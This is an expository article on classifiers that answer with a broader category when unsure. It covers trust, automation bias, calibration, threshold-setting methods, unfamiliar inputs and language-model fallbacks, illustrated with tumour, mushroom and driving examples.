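# Classifiers That Answer More Broadly When Unsure, and Whether This Makes People Trust Them Too Much

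## What it means for a classifier to fail gracefully, and what is in dispute

A classifier is a computer program that sorts things into categories. Given a photograph of an animal, it returns a name such as "Labrador" and its confidence, the probability between 0 and 1 that it assigns to that name. Classifiers are used to filter spam, read handwritten postcodes, and identify wildflowers from phone photos.

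The categories are often nested, as Labradors are within dogs and dogs are within animals. Engineers draw this hierarchy as a tree, with the root ("animal") at the top, coarse categories such as "dog" below it, and specific categories such as "Labrador", which technical papers call leaves, at the tips. A photograph that belongs to one category also belongs to every category above it, so "dog" can never be less probable than "Labrador" and can be much more probable. Suppose a photograph shows a wet, pale dog half hidden behind a bench, and the classifier assigns 0.48 to Labrador, 0.41 to golden retriever and 0.08 to all other breeds together. "Labrador" is the most probable breed but is still more likely wrong than right. The breeds add up to 0.97, so "dog" is close to certain.

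When a classifier is confident that a photograph shows a dog but unsure of the breed, someone has to decide what it should do. It can guess "Labrador" anyway, abstain by giving no answer or passing the picture to a person, or fall back to "dog", the more general answer that its confidence is high enough to support. Engineers call the fallback graceful failure because the program loses only part of its function, as a stalled escalator still works as a staircase. The choice usually depends on a threshold, the lowest confidence at which the program may give an answer, and designers have several rules for setting it.

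Wildlife research has tried both abstention and fallback. Conservationists' motion-triggered cameras take far more pictures than people can sort by hand. The platform that Wildlife Insights (2020) runs for these pictures used to abstain when its confidence in a species fell below 65%, and showed users "No CV Results" (CV for computer vision). In December 2020 it switched to fallback. The software began to add up the confidence within broader groups and show the next level at which the total passed 65%, and users saw the empty result up to 40% less often. Google's *SpeciesNet*, the classifier that the platform uses now, also falls back to broader groups. Its documentation says that a confident answer at the family level, or even just "animal", is better than a risky species name, and that the program returns "unknown" only when no other rule applies. Google released it as open source in 2025,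 and Birch and Morris (2026) report in *Where wild things roam* that more people use it than ever.

The nature app iNaturalist adopted fallback partly to make up for some accuracy it lost by shrinking its model to run on a phone. Its engineers explained in iNaturalist's *Vision Model Updates* in June 2019 that they kept the error rate about the same by letting the phone version answer at a higher taxonomic rank more often. They wrote that its results might be less specific but should not be less accurate.

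An early test by a writer for Canadian Geographic shows how this looks to a user. The writer uploaded a picture of a lime-green "ladybug" from Ecuador. The app was "pretty sure" that the insect belonged to the tribe Chrysomelini, and it listed ten possible species. The writer concluded that "at least it wasn't wrong". A few days later a human volunteer identified the species as *Calligrapha fulvipes*. Chrysomelini are leaf beetles, not ladybugs, so the app's broader answer had corrected the writer, though the article doesn't mention this.

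### One claim for fallback and two objections

Jack Valmadre, a computer scientist at the University of Adelaide, stated the case for such answers and the case against them in a single sentence. *Hierarchical classification at multiple operating points* (Valmadre, 2022) is mostly about technique. It covers how to trace the rise in correctness and the fall in detail as the threshold moves, and which ways of training a classifier give the best trade-off between the two. It ends with a short paragraph headed "Social impact". Such paragraphs are common at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared. According to Ashurst, Hine and Sedille (2021), the conference replaced its compulsory impact section with a checklist on which authors state whether they discussed potential negative effects on society.

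In favour of fallback, Valmadre writes that hierarchical classifiers may reduce some of the risks of misclassification, since they can "fail gracefully". Against it, the same sentence warns that this may make automatic classification more widespread, or may lead users to "place more trust in the system". Valmadre then advises caution wherever a classification has serious consequences, and adds a separate worry about trees. Categories on different branches of a tree cannot overlap, which may encourage an oversimplified view of the problem. (A tree that divides animals into "pets" and "livestock" has no good place for rabbits.)

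The objections assume that fallback reduces errors, or at least that people believe it does, since nobody would trust a classifier more or extend it to new uses if they thought it failed as badly as before. The worry is a rebound, in which increased use outweighs the lower error rate. If fallback halves the rate of harmful errors and organisations then classify three times as many things automatically, the number of harmful errors rises by half.

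Valmadre tests none of this. The experiments use two collections of labelled photographs, one of them covering 10,000 species, and no person ever sees the output. They measure how often the answers are correct, and the scoring counts every category above the true one as correct, so "animal" is a correct answer for any Labrador. Valmadre insists that nobody should report correctness without a measure of specificity. But a correct answer can still be harmful. Whether "dog" lowers the risk depends on what somebody does with that answer, which the experiments don't measure. They also don't measure what managers will automate or what users will come to believe. The sentence, which qualifies each claim with "may", is best read as a set of hypotheses.

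The objections also concern different people. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished three ways people go wrong with automation, and their terms are still used. Misuse is relying on automation too much. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, commonly because of false alarms. Abuse is designers and managers automating a task without due regard for the effect on human performance. More trust from users can lead to misuse. The decision to use automatic classification more widely is made before users are involved, and when it goes wrong it looks more like abuse. Evidence about users' trust is therefore weak evidence about wider use, and vice versa.

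### Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour

The "trust" in Valmadre's sentence should be distinguished from reliance, because trust by itself harms nobody. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work has largely built on, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does, such as following the answer, checking it or ignoring it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow.

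Circumstances often keep people from acting on their trust. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on, and they also list workload and self-confidence as influences on behaviour. Conversely, a researcher with 200,000 camera pictures and no assistants may accept a classifier's labels despite having a low opinion of it. So the objection about trust needs two steps that Valmadre's sentence leaves out: the extra trust has to change what people do, and that change has to let errors through.

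Over-reliance means following a system, or failing to check it, when its accuracy does not justify doing so. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a system when following it would give better results, as some paper-mill operators did when they refused to use automated controllers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, judged case by case. A coarse answer, which is true but incomplete, does not fit these definitions well. The review also reports recent evidence that measures of trust do not show whether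 people rely on AI appropriately.

An aviation experiment shows a gap between what people believe about an automated aid and how they act on it. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka had 80 undergraduates perform a simulated cockpit task. Half of them worked with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told them that the aid could err and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events out of 100 and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those with only the gauges missed 0.18. Participants with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Yet they underestimated its accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%.

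Skitka calls this pattern automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. It produces omission errors, where people overlook a problem because the machine did not report it, and commission errors, where they act on a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, found the bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Policy writers use the term more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) applies it to over-reliance in general. The narrower meaning is more useful for judging fallback, since people can also over-rely on a system because they lack time, not because they are biased.

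In Skitka's experiment, the students with the aid relied on it too much but still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. An experiment showing that people accept some of a classifier's mistakes therefore does not by itself show that they would do better without the classifier, or with one that always guesses.

### Two meanings of calibration

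"Calibration" means different things in writing on classifiers and in writing on human factors. A classifier's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the classifier is correct, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. This is a property of the program, and anyone with enough labelled photographs can check it. Valmadre uses this sense when suggesting that future work examine the effect of calibration.

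Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Checking calibration requires studying people as well as the program.

A classifier's confidence can be well calibrated while users' trust in it is not, and vice versa. A classifier may have perfectly calibrated confidence but an interface that hides the figures, so users treat an answer at 0.55 like an answer at 0.99. Or its figures may be too high, but experienced users may have learned to discount them by about the right amount. For the wet dog behind the bench, the 0.97 for "dog" is useful only if answers with that confidence are right about 97 times in 100. Even then, the person reading "dog" may draw the wrong conclusion about the app.

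The second meaning also shows why more trust is not in itself a fault. Lee and See advise engineers to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust", and a system that improves deserves more trust. When iNaturalist announced its update, one user wrote of a "huge sigh of relief" at seeing suggestions of genus or coarser groups where the app had commonly offered misleading species names. This user trusted the app more, and was well placed to judge it after doing quality control on the site. The objection holds only if trust grows more than accuracy does.

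When a classifier can fall back to a broader answer, "accuracy" can mean several things. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier must name a breed for each of 100 photographs of dogs. It gets 70 right, including 54 of the 60 on which its confidence is high and 16 of the other 40. If it instead answers "dog" for those 40, 94 of its 100 answers are true, and 90% of the breed names it still gives are right. But it names the correct breed in only 54 photographs, down from 70, because the fallback removes 16 right names along with 24 wrong ones.

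People are right to trust the classifier's statements more than before, and to put more faith in the word "Labrador" when it appears. But someone who hears "94% accurate" and relies on the classifier to sort a whole kennel by breed has made a mistake, because the program cannot do that job and now does less of it than before. This person's trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, which means trusting each function of a system separately rather than the system as a whole. Lacking it can also make people trust a classifier too little. An owner who photographs an obvious Labrador and gets "dog" may delete the app, even though its breed names have become more reliable.

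## How a classifier decides how specific to be

In the kennel example, the program named a breed when its confidence was high and answered "dog" otherwise. Real programs can do this with a rule that takes only a few lines of code. The rule uses the output of an ordinary classifier that was trained without the hierarchy, and the classifier doesn't need to be retrained.

### Climbing from the likeliest category

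The classifier first gives each specific category a raw score, which can be any number. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Those probabilities are often too high or too low. *Confident AI* (Davis, 2022) cites a target-recognition model tested for the US Air Force that was right 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. The most popular remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same number before the softmax step. Engineers choose the number that best matches confidence to accuracy on labelled photographs kept out of training. A number above 1 brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order.

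Suppose the raw scores are 4 for Labrador, 3 for golden retriever and 1 for Arctic fox. Softmax gives Labrador a probability of 0.71, and the two dogs together get 0.96. If the program first corrects the scores by dividing them by 2, Labrador gets 0.55 and the two dogs together get 0.88. With a threshold of 0.9, the program would answer "dog" before the correction and something broader after it.

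The next step is to give each coarse category the total probability of the specific categories below it, which is how the figures for "dog" were calculated. Davis points out that this works only if all the probabilities are calibrated, including the small ones, whereas the usual check covers only the highest probability for each photograph. Because calibrating all of them is difficult, Davis's method uses past cases to estimate how likely a coarse category with a given total is to be right, and compares that estimate with the threshold.

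*Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) calls the last step climbing. The program starts at the most likely specific category and checks whether its probability reaches the threshold. If not, it moves to the category directly above and checks again. The root always has probability 1, so the climb ends there if it hasn't ended earlier.

In their example, the classifier is given a photograph of a Labrador. It gives its highest probability, 0.29, to golden retriever, which is wrong. The three broader categories above golden retriever have total probabilities of 0.43, 0.59 and 0.85.

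| Threshold | Where the climb stops | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | golden retriever (0.29) | no |
| 0.40 | one level up (0.43) | yes |
| 0.50 | two levels up (0.59) | yes |
| 0.80 | three levels up (0.85) | yes |
| 0.90 | a broader category still | yes |

A program that can only answer or abstain would give the wrong breed at the lowest of these thresholds and no answer at the others. For a program that can climb to a broader category, the smallest step up makes the answer correct, and any further step only loses detail. Every category above a correct one is also correct, so raising the threshold can make a wrong answer right but can't make a right answer wrong.

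### Measuring how much an answer tells

Correctness is the share of answers that name the true category or any category above it. A program that always answers with the root scores 100%, so engineers also need a measure of detail. Goren and colleagues use coverage:

coverage = 1 − log(specific categories under the answer) / log(all specific categories)

In information theory, the logarithm of the number of equally likely possibilities measures the uncertainty among them. Coverage is the share of that uncertainty that an answer removes. A specific category has only itself under it, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so its coverage is 1. The root, which includes every category, scores 0. With 1,000 specific categories, an answer that leaves 10 of them open scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, and a "dog" category with 120 breeds scores 0.31.

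The formula treats all categories as equally common and equally important. If a mushroom app narrows 1,000 species down to two, its answer scores 0.90, even if one species is edible and the other deadly.

Each threshold gives an error rate and a coverage. Plotting these pairs for every threshold gives an operating curve, which shows how much less specific the answers become as the error rate falls. One large image classifier that Goren and colleagues tested was wrong on 13% of photographs when it always named a specific category. At a threshold of 0.77, it was wrong on 4%, with a coverage of 0.8.

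The area under such a curve is the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage, so it can be used to compare abstaining with climbing to a broader category. Goren and colleagues tested both methods on 1,115 classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The average error rate was 4.2% with abstention and 3.7% with climbing. The typical classifier's error rate fell by about 15%, a useful but modest improvement.

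When several categories exceed the confidence threshold, the method of choosing among them also matters. Valmadre uses a slightly different rule, which picks the most informative of these categories anywhere in the tree. Suppose a photograph gets a probability of 0.30 for Arctic fox and 0.10 for each of seven dog breeds. At a threshold of 0.6, Valmadre's rule gives "dog", which has a total probability of 0.70. Climbing starts at Arctic fox, the most probable single label, and stops at "canine", the first category that covers both foxes and dogs.

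If the animal is a dog, Valmadre's rule gives the better answer. If it is a fox, the rule would have been right at a threshold of 0.25 but is wrong at 0.6. With climbing, raising the threshold cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one. In the ImageNet comparison, a rule similar to Valmadre's improved on abstention by 7%, about half as much as climbing did. Goren and colleagues suggest that climbing does better because most classifiers learn to pick specific categories, so the most likely specific category is a good starting point.

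### Fixing the accuracy first

An older method starts from the accuracy that the user wants. Deng, Krause and colleagues, in *Hedging Your Bets* (2012), set a floor, such as 90% correct, and look for the most informative answers that stay above it. A correct answer earns a reward equal to the information it gives, measured in bits: the base-2 logarithm of the number of all specific categories, minus that of the number under the answer. A wrong answer earns nothing. For each photograph, the program picks the category with the largest value of

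(reward + λ) × probability

Here λ (lambda) is a bonus for being right, the same for every category. When λ is 0, the program maximises the expected information in its answer. When λ is very large, the differences in reward between categories hardly matter, and the program picks the most probable category, which is the root.

In the example of the wet dog behind the bench, the program assigned probabilities of 0.48 to "Labrador" and 0.97 to "dog". If there are 1,000 specific categories and 120 are dogs, "Labrador" carries 9.97 bits of information, "dog" carries 3.06 and the root carries none. With λ at 0, "Labrador" scores 4.8 and "dog" scores 3.0, so the program names the breed even though that answer is more likely to be wrong than right. With λ at 5, "Labrador" scores 7.2, "dog" 7.8 and the root 5, so the program answers "dog". The program chooses the root only when λ reaches about 99.

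The program finds λ by trying values on labelled photographs, halving the search range each time, until the accuracy just meets the floor. Deng and colleagues proved that this gives the most informative answers possible for that floor, as long as the probabilities vary smoothly between photographs and don't clump at a few values.

They tested the program on 1,000 ImageNet categories. The original classifier was poor by today's standards, naming the right specific category 41.5% of the time. With a floor of 90%, the program gave a specific category for 28% of photographs, an intermediate one for 55% and the root for 17%. Even without an effective floor, 70.5% of its answers were correct, and they carried slightly more correct information in total than the original classifier's. When a photograph shows a dog, replacing a wrong breed with "dog" improves both accuracy and the amount of correct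 information, because the wrong breed gives none.

### Choosing a threshold that meets a target

The climbing rule needs a confidence threshold, and setting it equal to the desired accuracy is a poor choice. If a user wants 90% accuracy and sets the threshold at 0.9, every accepted answer will have a confidence of at least 0.9, and many will be far above it. If the confidence is calibrated, accuracy will exceed 90% and the answers will be less specific than the target requires. If the confidence is too high, accuracy may fall below 90%.

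Goren and colleagues set the threshold using held-out data, which are labelled photographs the classifier did not learn from. For each photograph, they find the lowest threshold at which the climb ends in a correct category. This is 0 if the most likely specific category is right, and just above 0.29 for the supposed golden retriever. They sort these values from low to high. For a target of 95% and n photographs, they set the threshold to the value at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 photographs, that is the 95th value. Because raising the threshold never makes a correct answer wrong, the program will be right on at least 95 of the 99, and it should do about as well on new photographs.

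The guarantee defines "about as well" as a margin around the target accuracy. The user chooses a probability, such as 90%, and the method calculates the margin that accuracy on new photographs will fall within with that probability. More labelled photographs make the margin narrower. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) describes a related method that gives a guarantee for answers combining several categories from the tree.

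The guarantee depends on an assumption called exchangeability, which means that the new photographs must resemble the held-out ones as closely as if someone had shuffled them all together and split them at random. Moving a wildlife camera to another forest breaks this assumption, and a change of season may too. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all photographs, so a program that is right 95% of the time overall may be right 99% of the time on common breeds and 60% on a rare one.

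On ImageNet, where the assumption holds by design, the method hit its targets almost perfectly. Goren and colleagues ran it 1,000 times on each of the 1,115 classifiers, drawing a new set of 5,000 held-out photographs each time, and did the same with Deng and colleagues' method.

| Target accuracy | Average miss, Goren and colleagues | Average miss, Deng and colleagues | Coverage, Goren and colleagues | Coverage, Deng and colleagues |
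|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.02% | 0.73% | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 95% | 0.02% | 0.69% | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 99% | 0.02% | 0.63% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 99.5% | 0.02% | 0.40% | 0.26 | 0.13 |

The two methods keep about the same amount of detail up to 95% accuracy, and climbing keeps much more beyond that. But both lose a lot of detail over the last few points of accuracy. A program would score a coverage of 0.76 if each answer narrowed the 1,000 categories to about five, and 0.40 if each answer narrowed them to about 63. These are averages, and in practice some answers name the breed while others are almost too broad to be informative. At 99% accuracy, many answers are likely to be of little use.

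A classifier may seldom need to fall back on a broader answer when its threshold is lower and its task is easier. *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery* (2026) describes a classifier with a threshold of 0.6. At every level of its hierarchy, at least 92.5% of the predictions that the researchers could check stood without reverting to a coarser level. One level below the broadest, almost 6% fell short of the threshold, and abstaining would have left those insects without a valid answer.

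### Whether the classifier should learn the hierarchy

Some classifiers learn the hierarchy in training to help them choose how specific to be. Several do this from the top down. They estimate the probability that a photograph shows an animal, then the probability that an animal in such a photograph is a dog, and so on, multiplying the probabilities as they descend. Valmadre compared eight ways of training a classifier, using 50 photographs of each of 10,000 species, and found that a plain classifier with summed probabilities beat most of those designed to learn the hierarchy.

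Valmadre set each threshold so that 95% of the answers were correct and measured how much of the information in the true labels the answers kept. The plain classifier's answers kept 45.9%, and those of the two top-down designs kept 35.7% and 34.3%.

Valmadre's explanation is that broad groups are too varied to learn as single categories. To test this, Valmadre trained plain classifiers on labels from different levels of a seven-level hierarchy and compared how accurately they identified third-level groups. The classifier trained on third-level labels was right 82.7% of the time, and the one trained on species labels was right 87.3% of the time. Training on species labels apparently helps a classifier recognise the larger groups, even when users don't need to identify species.

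Two designs did better than the plain classifier. Valmadre introduced the first, which pushes the true category further from wrong categories than from the broader categories that contain it, and kept 50.7% of the information. The second lets related categories share part of their scores and kept 49.1%, but it did worse than the plain classifier when Valmadre trained both from scratch on ImageNet. Both designs still add up probabilities from the bottom of the tree.

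The comparison also shows that testing at only one threshold can lead an engineer to choose a design that does badly when high accuracy is required. At a threshold of 0.5, a design called Deep RTC had the best combined score for correctness and detail, 71.7 against 63.7 for the plain classifier. But when 95% of answers had to be correct, it kept only 17.6% of the information, the least of the eight designs.

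Some recent designs still have a separate output for coarse categories. *A neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (2026) uses one output for coarse categories and another for specific ones, each with its own threshold. If the specific output is confident and the coarse output gives too little probability to the group containing the specific answer, the program replaces the coarse answer with that group. Otherwise, it keeps the coarse answer. Thresholds of 0.5 for both outputs worked best.

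*H²EDL* (2026) examines the errors that remain in classifying skin lesions. None of the methods it compared improved the coarse decision that determines the number of errors, so they could differ only in the kind of error. Wrong answers from the paper's new method tended to stay within the right broad group, which is useful in a clinic because mistaking one type of mole for another does far less harm than calling a melanoma benign.

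### Photographs unlike anything in training

So far every photograph has belonged to a category that the classifier knows. Photographs from other categories are harder to handle, because softmax always divides a total probability of 1 among the known categories. Given an unknown breed of dog, the classifier may spread the probability evenly over similar breeds, and climbing then leads to the correct answer, "dog". But it may instead put 0.95 on one known breed that looks similar, and the program then names that breed without climbing. Testing on the held-out photographs cannot reveal this error because they contain no unknown breeds, and the accuracy guarantee no longer applies when such breeds appear.

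Deng and colleagues tried this early on by removing five categories, including German shepherd and ambulance, from a small version of their task. A classifier that must name a specific category is wrong on every photograph from the removed categories. Their classifier often found the right broader category, though how often depended on the category and the accuracy floor.

In *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification* (2022), Linderman, Zhang and colleagues ran a fuller test on 100 ImageNet categories, some of which they withheld from training. For a photograph from a withheld category, the right answer was the closest broader category the classifier knew, such as "bird" for a junco, a kind of American sparrow. At one setting of the threshold, their top-down classifier was right on 73% of the unfamiliar photographs and 74% of the familiar ones. It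 was right on about 83% of the familiar photographs when it could not fall back to a broader category, but the 74% also counts needlessly broad answers as errors.

Many of the errors on familiar photographs were answers that were too broad, usually by one level. On unfamiliar photographs, the common error was an answer that was too specific, such as the name of another bird for the junco. This second kind of error is more worrying because the user gets a confident, detailed and false answer about something the classifier wasn't trained on.

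The 73% may also overstate how well the method works, because most of the withheld categories were very different from those in training. Linderman and colleagues measured how often an unfamiliar photograph gets a lower confidence than a familiar one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. With one version of their classifier, it happened 95% of the time for categories very different from the known ones, but only 79% of the time for similar categories. A coarse answer would be most useful for these similar categories.

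The case for the plain classifier is also weaker when photographs show species that were missing from its training. Valmadre removed half of the species from training and scored the methods on each half, averaging correctness over all levels of detail. The plain classifier beat the better top-down design on known species, 69.3 to 63.4, but lost to it on unknown species, 49.5 to 51.6. The design that shares scores between related categories did best on both halves, with 70.6 and 52.3. The plain classifier is a sound choice where the categories are complete, as with the breeds in a kennel register, but a weaker one where unknown species may appear, as with a camera in a rainforest.

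### Language models that choose or write the broader answer

Many classifiers are now language models, which sort a message or question by picking from a written list of options. The list often ends with a fallback such as "Other". The model has to choose this fallback itself, whereas the climbing rule uses arithmetic to select a coarse category.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Fallback*, tested how reliably models choose a fallback option when it covers the correct category. They gave four models questions and requests to classify, each with fifteen ordinary options and one fallback that covered a defined group of other categories. Each text appeared once with its true category among the ordinary options and once with that category moved into the fallback group. The text was the same both times, so a model that recognised the category should have got both right.

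In a separate task, one model, Intern, correctly identified the category of 329 out of 500 general-knowledge questions. On those 329, it chose correctly 97.9% of the time when the category was on the list and 23.1% of the time when the right answer was the fallback option. The wording of the fallback option made a large difference. For example, Intern correctly identified "How far is it from Denver to Aspen?" as asking for a distance. When distance was one of the fallback categories, Intern chose the fallback if the option named those categories, but chose "mountain" if the option said only that it covered every category not on the list.

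Models still made mistakes when Xie and colleagues told them the correct category. One model, JevK5, made none when the category was on the list, but it chose the fallback only 71% or 15% of the time when it should have, depending on the wording. Other models did much better. The strongest, Kev, got every version of a request right for about 80% of texts on two of the three tests.

The researchers then tried a threshold, tuned on separate texts, that made the fallback easier to choose. Across all 500 questions, with the harder wording, Intern chose the fallback in 75.6% of the cases where it was correct, up from 22.6%. But it also chose the fallback unnecessarily for 20.6% of questions, up from 1.4%.

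A better remedy was to have the model name the category from the full list, then use a fixed table to convert that category into an option. Intern handled both versions of a question correctly 65.8% of the time this way, compared with 21.0% when it chose an option directly. The climbing rule similarly uses the model for recognition and ordinary code to choose the level. This gives designers a reason to handle the fallback in ordinary code where they can.

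A language model that writes free text has no fixed tree of categories, but it can still give a less specific answer. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) rewrites uncertain claims in more general terms and finds the same trade-off between truth and detail on two sets of factual questions.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) applies the climbing idea to long answers such as biographies. The paper's program splits a text into single claims and has the model rate its confidence in each. For a doubtful claim, the model writes a series of broader versions, and the program keeps the most specific one that passes the threshold.

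The same formula as before measures detail, but it counts people instead of categories. Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. Across five models, broadening doubtful claims instead of deleting them cut the average error rate by 21% on biographies and 13% on other topics. The method cannot catch false claims to which the model assigns high confidence, because they pass the threshold unchanged.

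Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained models to give the broader answer directly. They asked each model the same question 20 times and looked for the most precise answer that at least 16 of the replies supported. For example, if the replies about when a famous person was born disagreed on the day but agreed on 1879, they trained the model to answer "1879".

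Many of the errors such models make are only in the detail. Shortening Ministral's dates to just the year raised its accuracy from 38% to 75%. A fair test of the training therefore has to compare it with always cutting answers to one fixed level. Ellinger and Groh scored correct answers by how informative they were, gave abstentions zero and subtracted a point for each error. The three smaller models scored higher after training than with the best fixed level, though one did so only barely on dates, while the largest, Gemma 4 31B, scored lower.

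Learning to fall back can also make some of a model's answers worse. Gemma's accuracy on new kinds of question rose from 25% to 36% after this training, but its original answers were better in 1,103 cases. In 916 of these, Gemma had abstained before this training and gave a wrong answer afterwards.

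## The argument that fallback is safer

Goren and colleagues argue for fallback with a hypothetical case in which a hospital uses a classifier to sort brain scans by type of tumour. For one scan, the classifier assigns a probability of 0.33 to each of three malignant subtypes. If the confidence threshold is 0.9, a classifier that can only name a subtype or abstain will abstain, and the doctors get no warning. A classifier that can climb the hierarchy adds up the three probabilities and reports "malignant" with 99% confidence. Goren and colleagues argue that abstaining could delay treatment, while the broader answer could save the patient's life.

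The example is persuasive because "malignant" is much less likely to be wrong than any one subtype, doctors can act on it without knowing the subtype, and the mistake it prevents would do serious harm. The general argument for fallback holds only if all three conditions are true in most of the cases where a program gives a coarse answer, and any of them can fail while the others are met.

### Whether a correct coarse answer is useful

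An answer's usefulness depends on what people can do with it. The table below gives invented losses (higher is worse) for the tumour and for a wild mushroom of the genus *Amanita*, which includes the edible Caesar's mushroom and the deadly death cap.

| Coarse answer | Action | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| "malignant" | wait six months | 60 for every subtype |
| "malignant" | order a biopsy | 5 for every subtype |
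| "malignant" | start treatment for subtype A | 0 for subtype A, 30 for B or C |
| "Amanita" | throw it away | 1 if edible, 0 if deadly |
| "Amanita" | eat it | 0 if edible, 1,000 if deadly |

Fallback is safer than guessing only when the specific name would lead doctors to take a specific action. If the doctors are choosing between waiting and a biopsy, the biopsy is better for every malignant subtype, so they would order it whether the program answered "malignant" or guessed "subtype A", even if the guess was wrong. But if they would start treatment for subtype A based on the guess, the expected loss is about 20, because the guess is wrong two times in three. With "malignant" they order the biopsy, and the loss is 5.

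Fallback's advantage over abstention depends on what happens to the scans that get no answer. Goren and colleagues assume that the information is lost, but a hospital could have a radiologist read every such scan the same day. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues defend abstention on the grounds that the wider system should take over whenever a classifier is unsure. A car that cannot read a road sign, for example, can consult GPS data or alert the driver. In a hospital with a good procedure for unanswered scans, the main benefit of answering "malignant" is that the scan can go to the front of the queue.

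For the mushroom, no single action is best for both species. Someone who knows that the genus has deadly members will throw the mushroom away, as they probably would if the app gave no answer. Someone who doesn't know this may eat it. Given the losses in the table, eating it makes sense only if the probability of a death cap is below about 1 in 1,000, and "Amanita, 99%" doesn't indicate that probability.

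Fallback can even remove a warning. Suppose the program assigns 0.85 to death cap and 0.14 to Caesar's mushroom, and its threshold is 0.9. A program that always guesses would answer "death cap", while one that falls back would answer "Amanita". If the mushroom is a death cap, both answers are true and measures of correctness count them as equally good, but "Amanita" is much less useful to somebody deciding whether to eat it.

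Defenders of fallback can reply that the problem is the hierarchy. A genus groups mushrooms by ancestry, but an app for foragers could group them under "edible" and "poisonous". Engineers could keep the same classifier and add up its probabilities within the new groups.

In *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation*, Lanus, Wolodkin and Freeman (2025) use the example of a house cat to show that the severity of a mistake depends on the task. In work on DNA, mistaking the cat for a dog may be worse than mistaking it for a jaguar, which is a closer relative. For animal control officers monitoring a trail camera, the jaguar is probably the worse mistake. They score answers on a tree in which testers give each branch a weight, and the weights from the root to any tip add up to 1. An answer's score is the weight of the branches it shares with the truth minus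 the weight of those it doesn't share. They then rescale the score to between 0 and 1.

Suppose the testers give 0.8 for the correct upper branch and 0.2 for the correct lower one. If the upper branches separate the cat family from the dog family, calling a house cat a jaguar scores 0.8 and calling it a dog scores 0. If they separate pets from dangerous wildlife instead, jaguar scores 0 and dog scores 0.8.

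Besides a new grouping, the mushroom app needs a higher threshold for "edible". A specimen with a probability of 0.92 for Caesar's mushroom and 0.08 for death cap would pass a threshold of 0.9. Given the losses in the table, the program should answer "edible" only when its probability is at least about 0.999, and warn the user otherwise. Valmadre describes a rule that accounts for unequal losses. The designer assigns a loss to each answer in each possible case, and the program picks the answer with the lowest expected loss.

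Another remedy is to let an answer combine several parts of the tree. For example, the answer "death cap or Caesar's mushroom" keeps the warning that is lost when the classifier answers only "Amanita". *Set-valued prediction in hierarchical classification with constrained representation complexity* (Mortier, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2022) calls the usual limit to a single category "a very strong restriction" and proposes relaxing it while still limiting how complex an answer may be.

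These remedies work well when the designer knows what decision the user faces, but a general nature app serves both foragers and ecologists. An ecologist counting the *Amanita* in a wood has no use for the label "poisonous".

### Which errors fallback prevents

Moving up one level in the hierarchy corrects a wrong answer only if the program has confused two categories directly under the same broader one. In many hierarchies these are the mildest mistakes. A program that cannot distinguish a Labrador from a golden retriever can still answer "retriever". If it cannot distinguish a melanoma from a harmless mole, the first category that covers both may be "skin lesion". That answer avoids calling a melanoma harmless, but it gives the patient no more information than abstaining would.

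When Goren and colleagues weighted errors by severity, the advantage of climbing over abstention shrank from 14.9% to 4.7%. On their scale, an error is milder if the answer and the truth share a fairly specific broader category. The advantage probably shrank because many of the errors that climbing corrects are near misses, which count for little on this scale. But the scale measures distance in a tree of everyday nouns, which is a poor guide to harm. In a similar tree of mushrooms, mistaking a deadly death cap for an edible Caesar's mushroom would count as a near miss.

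Driving is a better test, because traffic law sets out what a driver must do about each kind of object. In *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, Mori, Brown and Peters (2023) built a hierarchy around these duties, much as defenders of fallback recommend. They listed the duties in the German road traffic regulations, such as letting pedestrians cross at a pedestrian crossing, and grouped the kinds of object that carry identical duties. They then placed each group below another that carries only some of its duties, with objects that carry no duties at the root. The finished tree has 39 legal categories on seven levels.

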